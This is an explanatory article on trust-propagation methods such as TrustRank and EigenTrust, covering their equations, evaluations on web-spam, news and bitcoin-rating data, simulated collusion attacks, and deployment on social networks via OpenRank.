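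Precision and recall require a threshold. Precision is the share of pages above the threshold that are good, and recall is the share of all good pages that are above it. Pages 2, 3, 4 and 5 are above a threshold of 0.1. Three of these are good, and there are four good pages altogether, so precision and recall are both 0.75. Only the two seeds are above a threshold of 0.14, which raises precision to 1 and lowers recall to 0.5.

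### The AltaVista test

For a realistic test, Gyöngyi and colleagues used AltaVista's index from August 2003. They grouped its several billion pages into 31 million sites and counted a link from one site to another if any page on the first linked to any page on the second. No other site linked to 13,197,046 of the sites (43%), which puts them in the same position as page 1. The team considered this tolerable because sites without incoming links also have the lowest possible PageRank and seldom appear near the top of search results.

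Gyöngyi then judged 1,000 sites by hand. The team drew 50 of them from each of 20 buckets with equal total PageRank, because a purely random sample would have consisted mostly of tiny sites that few searchers ever see. The sample included more than half of the 86 sites in the top bucket but only one in 100,000 of the 5 million in the bottom bucket.

Of the 1,000 sites, 252 turned out to be unusable:

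- 96 did not exist.
- 56 were empty.
- 43 were impossible to judge, mainly East Asian sites without an English translation.
- 35 were other names for sites better known under a different one.
- 22 hosted personal pages by so many people that no single verdict fitted.

Of the remaining 748 sites, 613 were good and 135 were spam. "Good" meant only that a site was free of spam. Thirteen of the good sites had no useful content and owed their high PageRank to banner advertisements. Leaving out the hosts of personal pages probably made the test easier, because anyone can post links on such sites, and approximate isolation is least likely to hold there.

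The same person chose the seeds and judged the sample, and the paper acknowledges the risk of bias. The team had looked for an outside expert, but people at search engine companies had no time, so Gyöngyi learned their methods by watching them work. Only five of the 748 sites were seeds, so the seeds' high scores had little effect on the results.

TrustRank did best at the top of the ranking. The team sorted the sites again by trust score, into buckets of the same sizes as before, and found almost no spam in the top five. Under PageRank, spam made up nearly 20% of the usable sample in the second bucket and half in the ninth and tenth. TrustRank moved spam sites from PageRank's second bucket down by seven buckets on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

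On the 500 sample sites with the highest PageRank, TrustRank's pairwise orderedness was about 0.95. It beat both PageRank and the ignorant trust function however many sites the team included. However, a pair of two good sites or two spam sites counts as correct whatever their scores, which inflates the figure. In the full sample, only 30% of the pairs contain one good site and one spam site. If the mix is similar among the top 500, random scores would achieve about 0.85, and 0.95 means that TrustRank ordered about five in six of the mixed pairs correctly.

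The results further down are much weaker. With a threshold that admits the top ten trust buckets, precision is 0.86 and recall is 0.55. Accepting every site in the sample would already give a precision of 0.82, since 613 of the 748 are good. Working back from the rounded figures gives roughly these numbers of sites:

| | Good | Spam | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 335 | 55 | 86% |
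| Below the threshold | 275 | 80 | 77% |

More than three quarters of the sites below the threshold were good too. A search engine could use the highest scores to keep spam out of the top results, but it shouldn't treat a low score as a sign of spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge that TrustRank can't separate good sites from bad ones at the low end, because these sites have too few incoming links. The precision of 0.86 also doesn't apply to the web as a whole, since prominent sites make up far more of the sample than of the web.

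### Tests on shared spam collections

Later researchers did not have to judge their own samples because Yahoo prepared two public collections, WEBSPAM-UK2006 and WEBSPAM-UK2007. Each contains a crawl of part of the .uk web and spam verdicts on a few thousand of its hosts (roughly, sites), according to *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (2010). *Web Spam Detection Using Multiple Kernels in Twin Support Vector Machine* (2016) reports that 22% of hosts in the 2006 collection are spam and another 16% are undecided, compared with 6% spam in the 2007 collection.

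Trust scores can be combined with other measures to detect spam. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues (2006), in *Link-based characterization and detection of web spam*, gave an automatic classifier several measures of each page, including its trust score and number of neighbours. The classifier detected 80.4% of the spam in their sample and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the good pages. At the 6% spam rate of the 2007 collection, a classifier this accurate would catch 48 of the 60 spam sites in every 1,000 sites and wrongly flag about 10 good ones. TrustRank's contribution cannot be determined from the combined result.

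A single author had labelled that sample. *Link Analysis for Web Spam Detection* (Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues, 2007), by the same team, used a larger collection that more than 20 volunteers had labelled. The best classifiers that used only links performed about as well as the best ones that used the text of the pages. The paper still recommends using both links and text. A spammer can easily copy a respectable site and change a few links on each page, and the copy may pass every test of its text. Link farms take more resources to build and maintain, but some spam pages have links that look ordinary.

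Fercoq (2012), in *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection*, tested TrustRank on its own, using the 105.9 million pages of the 2007 collection. The collection has separate sets of labels for training and testing. Fercoq used the pages labeled good in the training set as seeds and treated a low trust score as a sign of spam. With the threshold set to find 80% of the spam (a recall of 0.80), 30% of the flagged pages were spam (a precision of 0.30).

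The precision of 0.30 is probably too high because Fercoq included the seeds in the evaluation. They make up about 70% of the evaluated pages, and TrustRank never misclassifies a seed as spam. Its precision fell quickly on the other pages.

Fercoq compared TrustRank with two methods that also use known spam. Anti-TrustRank, which spreads distrust backward along links from known spam, had a precision of 0.13. MaxRank, Fercoq's own method, had a precision of 0.87. It models a surfer who tries to avoid known spam and reach known good pages, and who can ignore links but is penalised for doing so. The evaluation favours MaxRank because the method had been given the labels of many of the spam pages as well as the good ones. However, Fercoq reports that MaxRank stays precise on pages whose labels it had not been given.

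As in the AltaVista test, a low trust score was poor evidence of spam. Fercoq also found that many pages have trust scores much lower than their PageRank. A search engine that replaced PageRank with TrustRank would therefore push many pages far down the results, including some good ones.

### Rating news sites by their links

In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to news. Judging reliability is harder than detecting spam, because a site can be free of spam and still publish false stories. They built a network of 17,057 English-language news sites from the links in 103 million articles. They then labeled 5,332 sites by combining reliability ratings from several sources, including the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check and Wikipedia's list of sources that its editors have discussed. Only 2,117 of the labeled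 sites (40%) appeared in the network.

The version of their method closest to TrustRank gives site p the score

ρ(p) = r(p) + α · Σ w(q,p) · ρ(q)

where the sum runs over every site q that links to p, and w(q,p) is the share of q's links that go to p. The starting value r(p) is 1 for a site known to be reliable, −1 for one known to be unreliable, and 0 for all others. If every labelled site were reliable and every site divided its links evenly, this would rank sites exactly as TrustRank does, because dividing the TrustRank equation by 1−α gives the same formula up to a constant factor. The new features are that a site receives more trust from those that cite it often, and that unreliable sites pass on distrust.

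Burdisso and colleagues tested the method by hiding a fifth of the labels, predicting them from the rest, and repeating this until they had predicted every label. They counted sites of mixed reliability as unreliable. The method classified 82.0% of the 2,117 sites correctly, a modest gain of 5 percentage points over calling every site reliable. On a smaller set of 400 sites, it classified 83.8% correctly, compared with 77.0% for an earlier classifier that used each site's text, audience and background information.

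The team also tried a version that classifies a site by the sites it links to. It classified only 70.3% of the 2,117 sites correctly, worse than labeling them all reliable. This supports TrustRank's rule of passing trust only forward along links.

They also compared their scores for 85 sites with those of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the sites in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

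| Method | Rank correlation with NewsGuard |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 0.54 |
| Judging sites by where their links lead | 0.30 |
| Spreading reliability forward along links | 0.67 |
| The same, with the labels of the 85 sites supplied | 0.80 |

The 0.80 reported in the abstract was measured when the method had already been given the reliability label of each site. The 0.67 is a better guide to how it would do on sites that nobody has checked. PageRank, which uses no labels, achieves 0.54, so much of the agreement with NewsGuard may come from popular news sites also tending to be reliable. In the classification test, the method was given labels for about one site in ten, a far larger share than TrustRank's seeds, which were one site in 174,000.

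Sites that nobody links to remain a problem. Burdisso and colleagues suggest giving sites missing from their network a score of 0 and reading that score as "unknown". But their classification test counts a site that scores 0 as unreliable.

*Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* tests restarts from reliable news sites on a much larger network of 93.9 million domains of every kind and 1.6 billion links. Compared with ordinary PageRank, the scores of reliable news sites rose by a factor of 646 on average. Most of that increase must come from the restarts themselves, because the reliable sites in the test were also the seeds. The scores of unreliable news sites also rose, by a factor of 4.7. This is probably because news sites of all kinds are closer to other news sites than most of the web is, so restarting at reliable news sites favours news in general.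 An unreliable news site could therefore overtake a good gardening site, even though it falls further behind reliable news sites.

### How well link-based ratings hold up over time

The web's links change quickly. In the maps that Kondrup and colleagues built for October, November and December 2024, about half of the domains appeared in all three months, but only 19% of the 2.2 billion distinct links did. Some of this turnover may only reflect which pages the crawler visited.

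The team trained neural networks to classify domains as credible or not in one month, then tested them on the next month's map.

| Trained on | Information used | Accuracy in the same month | Accuracy in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | links | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| October | links and text | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| November | links | 74.3% | 54.0% |
| November | links and text | 81.5% | 79.2% |

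Without the text, the networks did little better than guessing after a single month. Kondrup and colleagues suspect that the changing links caused this. Another possible reason is that the link-only networks started from random numbers for each domain, which gave them no stable features to use a month later. TrustRank would not fail in this way, because it does not learn from past links and can be run again on a new map. Its scores would still change as the links do, and a good site could lose much of its trust because a few other sites had removed their links.

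Links carry information that a language model may lack. The team asked GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, to rate domains from their names alone, and it was right 52.8% of the time. Web search raised this only to 54.4%, well below the link-only network's 68.9% for December. Without web search, the model gave no rating for about 40% of the domains, usually because it had too little information about them.

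Credibility also means different things for different kinds of site. The labels cover misinformation, phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords) and malware, and some come from general lists compiled by volunteers. Kondrup and colleagues trained one network only on the misinformation labels, using links and text, and tested it on domains of every type. It classified 47.1% of them correctly, which is worse than giving every domain the same answer. Most of the test domains came from phishing lists, and a network trained only on phishing labels classified 76.4% correctly. Seeds checked for accurate reporting may therefore be of little use for finding phishing sites.

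## Spreading trust along ratings: EigenTrust

A web link records only that someone chose to make it. Peers in a file-sharing network can rate each other after every download, so links between them can reflect first-hand experience and vary in weight. Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust for networks such as Gnutella, where malicious peers answered almost any search with a decoy file. They judged peers rather than files because a malicious peer can produce any number of bad files until the network shuts it out. They wanted a method that needed no central authority, let peers stay anonymous, and gave newcomers no advantage, so that peers with bad reputations could not benefit from rejoining under new names.

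### From ratings to trust scores

Peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. The result is its local trust in j:

s(i,j) = sat(i,j) − unsat(i,j)

These totals are easy to abuse, since a malicious peer could report a million good downloads from a partner. EigenTrust therefore changes every negative value to zero and divides each peer's ratings by their sum:

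c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σ max(s(i,k), 0)

where the sum runs over every peer k. Each peer's opinions now add up to 1, however many downloads it reports. A peer with no positive opinion of anyone gives all its trust to the pre-trusted peers, which are EigenTrust's seeds.

If peer i has never downloaded from peer k, it can ask the peers it trusts about k and weight each answer by how much it trusts the peer that gave it. The result is Σ c(i,j) · c(j,k), summed over every peer j. Peer i can then ask the peers that those peers trust, and so on. In a well-connected network, every peer that continues long enough gets the same list of scores.

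A malicious collective can defeat this version. If its members rate only each other, any trust that enters the group never leaves. Kamvar and colleagues therefore return some trust to the seeds in every round:

t(j) = α · Σ c(i,j) · t(i) + (1−α) · d(j)

where the sum runs over every peer i, and d(j) is peer j's restart probability, as before. This is the TrustRank equation, except that a peer's trust splits in proportion to its ratings, not equally. Kamvar and colleagues write a for 1−α and describe it only as "some constant less than 1". In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

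### Four peers worked by hand

Suppose a network has four peers. A is the only seed, B is honest, and C and D collude. C sends A mostly good files, while D sends only bad ones. C and D also give each other made-up good ratings.

| Rater | Rated peer | Good downloads | Bad downloads | Local trust | Share of rater's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| A | C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
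| A | D | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| B | A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | C | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| C | D | 1 (invented) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | C | 1 (invented) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With α at 0.85, the scores satisfy four equations:

t(A) = 0.85 × t(B) + 0.15

t(B) = 0.85 × 0.75 × t(A)

t(C) = 0.85 × (0.25 × t(A) + t(D))

t(D) = 0.85 × t(C)

The first two give t(A) = 0.15/0.458, or about 0.33, and t(B) = 0.21. Putting A's score into the other two gives 0.25 for C and 0.21 for D. The next table adds two variations. In one, half of the trust returns to A in every round. In the other, A has had two more bad downloads from C, so A's local trust in C is zero.

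| Peer | α = 0.85 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.85, A no longer trusts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| B, honest | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| C, partner of D | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D, sends only bad files | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the first column, C and D both outrank B, though D does so only narrowly (0.213 against 0.209). C receives a quarter of the trust that A passes on, and C and D then pass it back and forth, losing only 15% at each step. Without restarts, they would end up with all the trust in the network. When α is 0.5, B ranks well above both. The choice of α can thus decide whether a collective succeeds, but unfortunately Kamvar and colleagues do not report the value they used.

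### What the scores leave out

A has received four bad files from D, but EigenTrust treats A's opinion of D as zero, as if A had never received a file from D. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust can't distinguish a stranger from a known cheat. EigenTrust also ignores B's bad experience with C. A and B together have received four good files and six bad ones from C, yet C scores higher than B because only A's positive rating counts.

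As a partial remedy, Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer can average the network's scores with its own opinions. If A gives the two equal weight, B gets 0.48 and D only 0.11. This helps A, which has already met D, but a newcomer would still see D's score of 0.21.

Dividing by the sum also discards the size of the original ratings. B gives A all its trust after four net good downloads, and would do the same after one or four hundred. If a rater gives two peers equal shares, they may both be excellent or both be mediocre. Kamvar and colleagues accept this because the division keeps the total amount of trust fixed. Otherwise the network would have to rescale everyone's score in each round, which takes a lot of work when no central computer holds the scores.

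The subtraction also ignores the total amount of feedback, so a peer with 10 good downloads and no bad ones earns the same local trust as a peer with 110 good and 100 bad. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, divide the difference by that total, which would give the first peer about 1 and the second about 0.05.

### Does good service imply honest rating?

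A peer earns its score by serving good files, and the score also determines how much its ratings of other peers count. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that peers who are honest about their files are also likely to rate others honestly.

That is plausible for ordinary users, who have little to gain from a false rating, but a user with a carefully kept music collection may still be careless about rating other people's files. The argument is much weaker for attackers, because they can serve good files just to make their ratings count. In the example, A cannot tell from C's three good files whether C's opinion of D is sincere.

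TrustRank has the same difficulty, but its checker looked at the sites each candidate seed linked to, which gave some evidence of the candidate's judgement. Kamvar and colleagues describe no such check for EigenTrust's seeds. For peers other than the seeds, the only evidence that their ratings deserve weight is their record of serving files.

### How other peers keep the score

In EigenTrust, several other peers, called score managers, compute each peer's score, because a malicious peer that computed its own could report a high one. Each manager is chosen with a different hash function, which turns the peer's identifier, such as its internet address, into a position in a shared address space. The peer responsible for that position becomes the manager. Anyone who wants a peer's score asks all of its managers and uses the majority answer.

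Peers can't choose their own positions, so a malicious peer can't arrange to manage its own score. Managers also don't know whose score they are computing, which makes it hard for them to favour a partner.

The vote still fails if too many of a peer's managers are malicious. Kamvar and colleagues say that a collective with more than 40% of the peers could influence the scores, but a smaller one may be able to as well. In their illustration, each peer has three managers. If 40% of peers are malicious and managers are chosen at random, about 35% of peers will have a malicious majority among their three. More managers per peer would lower that figure as long as most peers are honest. Kamvar and colleagues also report that EigenTrust works with up to 70% of peers in a malicious collective, but those simulations assume that the managers compute every score correctly.

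### Simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust only in simulation. Their standard network has 60 good peers, 3 seeds and 42 malicious peers. Good peers mistakenly send a bad file 5% of the time. The malicious peers have an advantage because they connect to the ten best-connected peers when they join and answer many more searches than the seeds do.

When several peers offer a file, the downloader chooses one at random, with probability proportional to its trust score. The downloader also has a 10% chance of choosing a peer whose score is zero, so that newcomers can earn a reputation. In a test where downloaders always chose the peer with the highest score, one peer in a network of 20 good peers ended up serving almost every file it had. A different peer came to dominate in each run, so its position came more from early luck than from better service. Always choosing the highest-scoring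 peer was also no better at preventing bad downloads.

In the simplest attack, malicious peers act alone, always send bad files and rate bad files as good. In the next attack, they form a ring in which each peer gives all its trust to the one after it. When 40% of peers were in such a ring, about 87% of downloads were bad if peers chose sources at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of that 10% to mistakes by good peers, which make 5% of downloads bad even when no peer is malicious. Some of the rest probably comes from the choices set aside for peers with a score of zero.

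The ring is fairly easy to handle because its members never send a good file. Good peers have no reason to rate them well, so almost no trust enters the ring to circulate. C and D are in this position in the last column of the example. Even here, the seeds are essential. Kamvar and colleagues report that without them, malicious peers greatly raised their scores by forming a ring.

Malicious peers do much more damage when they camouflage themselves by sending some good files than when they form a ring. In a network of 53 good peers, including the 3 seeds, and 20 malicious ones, the damage was greatest when half of the malicious peers' files were good. In that case, 28% of all downloads were bad, nearly three times the rate for the ring, with about half as many malicious peers.

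Kamvar and colleagues reply that camouflage requires many good uploads. In one case, malicious peers had to provide 1,850 good files to get 5,000 bad ones downloaded. Once more than 20% of their files were good, each further increase in that share added more good uploads than bad downloads. Peers that send mostly bad files also lose their good ratings in the long run. I find the argument about good uploads persuasive for an attacker who wants to stop people sharing files, such as a record company, but less so for one who wants to spread a particular bad file and doesn't mind also serving popular songs.

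Attackers can also divide the work. "Spies" send only good files, earn good ratings, and give all their trust to partners that send bad files. Because a spy never sends a bad file, other peers have no reason to lower their ratings of it. Kamvar and colleagues estimate that attackers using this strategy need about 400 good uploads to achieve 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 for camouflage. Elsewhere in the paper they put the number for spies at 500, which is still lower than for camouflage.

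The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the spy network had 40 malicious peers and the camouflage network had 20. Kamvar and colleagues also report that 40 malicious peers with no spies caused almost as many bad downloads while making only about 100 good uploads, so the number of attackers may explain much of the difference. Independent work does give the basic worry some support. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found EigenTrust very effective against three kinds of attack but poor against one in which two kinds of malicious peer cooperate. They propose combining it with other measures of reputation, and Donato, in *Reputation Management Metrics*, reports that the combinations reduced bad downloads more than EigenTrust alone.

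### Two attacks without a simulation

Kamvar and colleagues discuss two further attacks that they did not simulate. In the first, one attacker creates thousands of false nodes. Each sends a bad file as soon as someone chooses it, then disappears, and a new one replaces it. Bad ratings don't stop this attack because the nodes rely on the 10% of choices that go to peers with a score of zero.

That rule limits the direct damage to about a tenth of downloads, but honest newcomers also start with a score of zero, so thousands of false nodes would leave them almost no chance of being chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new user do some work to join, such as reading distorted text that computers of the time could not read. The security of the whole system would then depend on how well that test keeps out automated accounts.

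In the second attack, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests and a good file otherwise. A user who downloads from it a hundred times gives it a local trust of 98, almost as high as a perfect peer's. Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust does not solve this problem. They consider it less serious for networks in which people mostly share music and films, where a bad file wastes a little time. A score that balances good experiences against bad ones protects users poorly when a single bad experience can do great harm.

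### Criticism of the pre-trusted peers

*Trust beyond reputation* (2011) calls reliance on pre-trusted peers EigenTrust's main drawback. Everyone is supposed to trust these peers, which may be unrealistic. They are also obvious targets for attack, and EigenTrust cannot ensure that they stay trustworthy even if they withstand attacks.

Kamvar and colleagues hoped that anonymity would protect the seeds. In their simulations, the seeds scored above average but seldom had the highest scores, so an attacker could not immediately identify them by score. An attacker may still find them fairly easily by narrowing the search to the higher-scoring peers. If α were 0.85, each of three seeds would get at least 0.05 from restarts alone, about five times the average score in a network of 105 peers.

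Several later methods do without fixed seeds. PowerTrust replaces them with the most reputable peers, which the network selects as it runs. This avoids choosing seeds in advance, but a collective that gained high scores could get its own members selected. *Absolute Trust* (2016) proposes a method that needs neither pre-trusted peers nor EigenTrust's division of ratings.

Wu and Konstantinidis compared these methods on ratings from two bitcoin trading marketplaces, Bitcoin-OTC (5,881 users) and Bitcoin-Alpha (3,783 users). The table gives the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen high-reputation user above a randomly chosen low-reputation one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

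| Method | Bitcoin-OTC | Bitcoin-Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EigenTrust | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| PowerTrust | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Absolute Trust | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Wu and Konstantinidis's method | 0.83 | 0.84 |

EigenTrust did better than the two methods that drop its fixed seeds, but no better overall than PageRank. These results don't measure how well any of the methods catches cheats, because Wu and Konstantinidis took their high- and low-reputation labels from the ratings themselves. A method does well if it agrees with the ratings, whether or not they are honest.

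Wu and Konstantinidis also object that peers in EigenTrust face no consequences for vouching for a cheat. Their own method adds a separate network of endorsements. When a member receives bad ratings, everyone who endorsed it loses some reputation, and those who endorsed the endorsers lose a smaller amount. In principle, a spy would then lose reputation for its partners' bad files. But the method already scored 0.83 and 0.84 on ratings alone, and adding endorsements, which the team had to borrow from the review site Epinions, hardly changed the figures (0.81 and 0.85). These tests therefore provide little evidence for penalising endorsers.

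### EigenTrust on social networks

EigenTrust is now in use on social networks, mainly through OpenRank, a system from Karma3 Labs. On Farcaster, OpenRank builds links from what users do. In its "engagement" ranking, a like or a follow counts as 1, a repost as 3, a reply as 6 and a mention as 12. None of these actions can count against anyone, as a bad download rating can, so a user who replies to a spammer to complain gives the spammer as much weight as six likes would.

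Karma3 Labs argues that a cluster of spam accounts can barely raise a profile's rank, because the accounts have low ranks themselves. This follows from the equation as long as trusted users ignore the spammers, but the company reports no test of the claim. Real users do reply to spam, and each reply passes some trust to the spam accounts.

Money can depend on these rankings. Farcaster users tip each other with a cryptocurrency token called DEGEN, and from 28 May 2024 the amount a user could give away depended on OpenRank's engagement score. According to *DEGEN Tips Ultimate FAQ V8* (2024), a user-written guide, the aim was to reduce spam and make the system harder to manipulate with false accounts. The guide adds that only the 1,000 top-ranked users would receive a meaningful allowance. It also reports a "significant problem": the top-tier users "are all English", presumably meaning English-speaking.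 This would be expected if the seeds came mostly from one language community.

*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of payments on Farcaster, is the closest thing to an outside evaluation. It values the DEGEN that users received under this reward scheme at $49.6 million, most of it presumably from before the switch to OpenRank. That is a large incentive to manipulate the score that determines who gets it. The study also found that the share of recipients who were new peaked at 59% in late April 2024, fell to 30% by late May and was about 16% in June and July, after which the rewards ended.

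Newcomers' share had already halved by the time of the switch, and fewer people were left who had never received a reward, so the new ranking may not be what shut newcomers out. We also can't tell from these figures whether OpenRank reduced spam. Yang and colleagues found that most of the token rewards they studied led users to post more without improving the quality of their posts, as measured by likes and reposts. Users will adapt to any score that earns them rewards, and the obvious way to adapt to OpenRank's weights is to provoke replies and mentions.

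Other deployments differ mainly in their seeds. Karma3 Labs' *Ranking Strategies on Lens* describes rankings on Lens, another social network, that start from ten hand-picked profiles. For Retro 5, a funding round run by the blockchain project Optimism, OpenRank scored software developers and their code, starting from Optimism's own repositories. According to *Create your own Developer Reputation Scores*, the network behind these scores covered more than 30,000 repositories, and a variant of EigenTrust scored developers and repositories together.

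The choice of seeds can visibly change the ranking. An operator of a similar service on the social network Nostr, who posts as nostrich, computed scores for 51,000 accounts from several sets of seeds and found that the top 200 changed significantly. The operator does not say by how much. The method was PageRank with restarts at the seeds, whose equation has the same form as EigenTrust's.

OpenRank also has a counterpart to score managers. EigenCloud, a company that provides computing services for OpenRank, describes one group of computers that calculates the scores and another that checks the results. This protects against incorrectly calculated scores, but a spy's ratings would still pass the check. EigenCloud suggests using such scores to rank AI agents that make payments on their own, and a benchmark called EigenBench already applies EigenTrust's calculation to language models that judge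 one another's answers.

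## Deciding how fast trust falls with distance

A link from a good node may lead to a bad one, so trust becomes less reliable with each step away from the seeds. Suppose that 4.4% of good nodes' links lead to bad nodes, and that bad nodes never link back. A surfer who starts at a seed and only follows links has a 96% chance of still being on a good node after one step, 80% after five and 64% after ten. The 4.4% is the higher of two rates from the misinformation data of Sehgal and colleagues. At the lower rate, 0.62%, the chance after ten steps is 94%. How fast trust should fall therefore depends on how often good nodes link to bad ones, which varies between networks.

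### A limit on the number of steps

Before settling on TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues considered a simple limit on distance. A page gets a score of 1 if a good seed can reach it in M steps or fewer along a path that avoids pages that failed the check. Other pages keep their scores from the ignorant trust function, 0 if they failed the check and ½ otherwise.

They applied this rule to their seven-page web, this time supposing that the checker had passed pages 1 and 3 and failed page 6. The first three rows of the table give their results, and the last row shows what happens when the same rule is applied for one more step.

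| Step limit M | Page that gains trust | Precision | Recall | Pairwise orderedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (good) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 (good) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 (bad) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 7 (bad) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.62 |

Two steps are ideal here. The third step crosses the only link from a good page to a bad one, and page 5 then scores as high as the seeds. Nothing reduces the trust that page 5 passes on, so page 7 gets full trust at the next step. A search engine could not know in advance that two was the right limit, because it would not have verdicts on all the pages.

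### Dampening, splitting and shortest distance

Reducing trust gradually does less harm when a link leads to a bad page. Dampening, one way to do this, multiplies trust by a factor β, less than 1, at every step. A page one link from a seed gets β, and a page two links away gets β².

Dampening needs a further rule for pages with several incoming links. Suppose a seed links to pages 2 and 3, and page 2 also links to page 3. Page 3 gets β by the direct route and β² by the longer one. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggest using either the larger value or the average. If β is 0.85, the average is 0.79, so under averaging, page 2's endorsement oddly lowers page 3's score.

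Trust splitting adds the contributions instead. If a seed with two outgoing links and a seed with three both link to the same page, that page gets 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.83. Dampening by 0.85 as well would reduce this to 0.71.

Neither technique is enough by itself. With dampening alone, the trust a page passes to each page it links to doesn't depend on how many links it has, so a carelessly edited page one link from a seed could give ten thousand spam pages β² each. With splitting alone, trust does not fall along a chain of pages that have one link each, so the hundredth page gets as much as the first. TrustRank uses both techniques, but Gyöngyi and colleagues left how they interact to future research.

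Another option is to score each page by its shortest distance from a seed. This is closely related to TrustRank, which multiplies trust by α/ω for each link it follows from a page with ω links. If that link has length ln(ω/α), adding lengths along a path is equivalent to multiplying TrustRank's factors, so the shortest path carries the most trust. Shortest distance counts only this path, whereas TrustRank adds up the trust from all paths.

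| Rule | Effect of one more step | Effect of more links on the endorsing page | Effect of a second path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of M steps | none up to M, then no trust | none | none, unless it is within the limit and the first is not |
| Dampening alone | multiplies trust by β | none | depends on the rule for combining paths |
| Splitting alone | none | divides trust further | adds trust |
| TrustRank | multiplies trust by α | divides trust further | adds trust |
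| Shortest distance | adds the link's length | depends on how one sets the lengths | none, unless it is shorter |

### Adding up the paths

The TrustRank equation, t = αTt + (1−α)d, does not mention distance, but substitution brings it out. Replacing the t on the right-hand side with the whole right-hand side gives

t = (1−α)d + (1−α)αTd + α²T²t

Each further substitution adds a term for paths that are one link longer. After n substitutions the remainder is αⁿTⁿt, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This leaves

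t = (1−α) Σ α^k T^k d

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. T^k d gives the surfer's chance of being on each node after exactly k clicks from a seed. It counts every path of k links and splits trust at each page along the way.

A node at least D steps from every seed gets nothing from the terms before k = D. The entries of T^k d never add up to more than 1, because trust does not grow as it moves. All the nodes at this distance or beyond therefore share at most

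(1−α)(α^D + α^(D+1) + …) = α^D

of the total trust.

| Steps from the nearest seed | Largest possible share, α = 0.85 | Largest possible share, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.61 | 0.125 |
| 5 or more | 0.44 | 0.031 |
| 10 or more | 0.20 | 0.001 |

A network reaches these limits only if every path leads steadily away from the seeds, and in practice many links lead back towards them. In the three-page example, spam page C was two steps from the seed and scored 0.16, far below the limit of 0.72. Still, the usual α of 0.85 lets a lot of trust travel far from the seeds.

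The same sum gives the cost in spam. Suppose that at every step a share ε of the trust leaving good nodes goes to bad ones, and none of it comes back. Good nodes then hold (1−α) Σ α^k (1−ε)^k of all trust, and bad nodes hold the rest, which is

αε / (1−α+αε)

With ε at 4.4%, bad nodes hold 20% of all trust when α is 0.85 but only 4% when α is 0.5. MeritRank, a later reputation method, also uses decay to limit how much false nodes can gain. However, a low α favours nodes close to the seeds. At 0.5, the seeds keep at least half of all trust, and distant good nodes rank lower along with the bad ones.

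### Why a distant page can still score high

The limit of α^D applies to distant nodes as a group, so a single one may get almost nothing or a large part of the group's share.

Splitting is the usual reason for a very low score. Suppose there is one seed, every page has ten links, and a single path of three links leads from the seed to some page. With α at 0.85, the page receives 0.15 × 0.85³/10³, or about 0.00009, through that path. Dampening removes 39% of the trust along the way, while splitting divides it by 1,000, so the number of links per page matters much more here than α.

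Many paths can have the opposite effect. Suppose a seed links to ten pages, each links only to page X, and X links back to the seed. With α still at 0.85, the seed scores 0.39, each of the ten pages scores 0.033, and X scores 0.28. X is farther from the seed than the ten pages but scores 8.5 times as high because it receives trust from all of them. Under the shortest-distance rule, with the link lengths given above, X would rank just below the ten pages.

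TrustRank's result is better if ten different people each decided that X was worth linking to, but shortest distance is safer if one person runs all ten linking pages.

### Measurements on social networks

Some social networks ask members to rate how much they trust one another. Researchers can hide one of these ratings, estimate it from the remaining paths, and compare the estimate with the real rating. They can also test whether members have similar tastes to the people they trust. Two widely used methods, TidalTrust and MoleTrust, restrict how far trust can propagate.

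TidalTrust comes from Golbeck's 2005 dissertation, *Computing and Applying Trust in Web-based Social Networks*. Golbeck used it on FilmTrust, a site where members rated films and how much they trusted their friends' taste. To predict how much a member would like a film, the site looked for friends who had rated it. If it found none, it moved outward one link at a time until it reached someone who had. It ignored everyone farther away, kept the most trusted raters at that distance, and averaged their ratings.

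*Generating Predictive Movie Recommendations from Trust in Social Networks* (Golbeck, 2006) tested these predictions on the roughly 350 members who had social connections. A member with at least one connection could get a prediction for 95% of films. Overall, the predictions were no closer to members' own ratings than each film's average rating was, but they were significantly closer when the member's rating differed from the average by at least half a star. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the average is bound to predict badly in cases chosen because the member disagreed with it.

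The test also doesn't compare predictions from direct friends with those from friends of friends, so it doesn't measure how quickly agreement fades with distance. FilmTrust can still show whether people share the tastes of those they trust.

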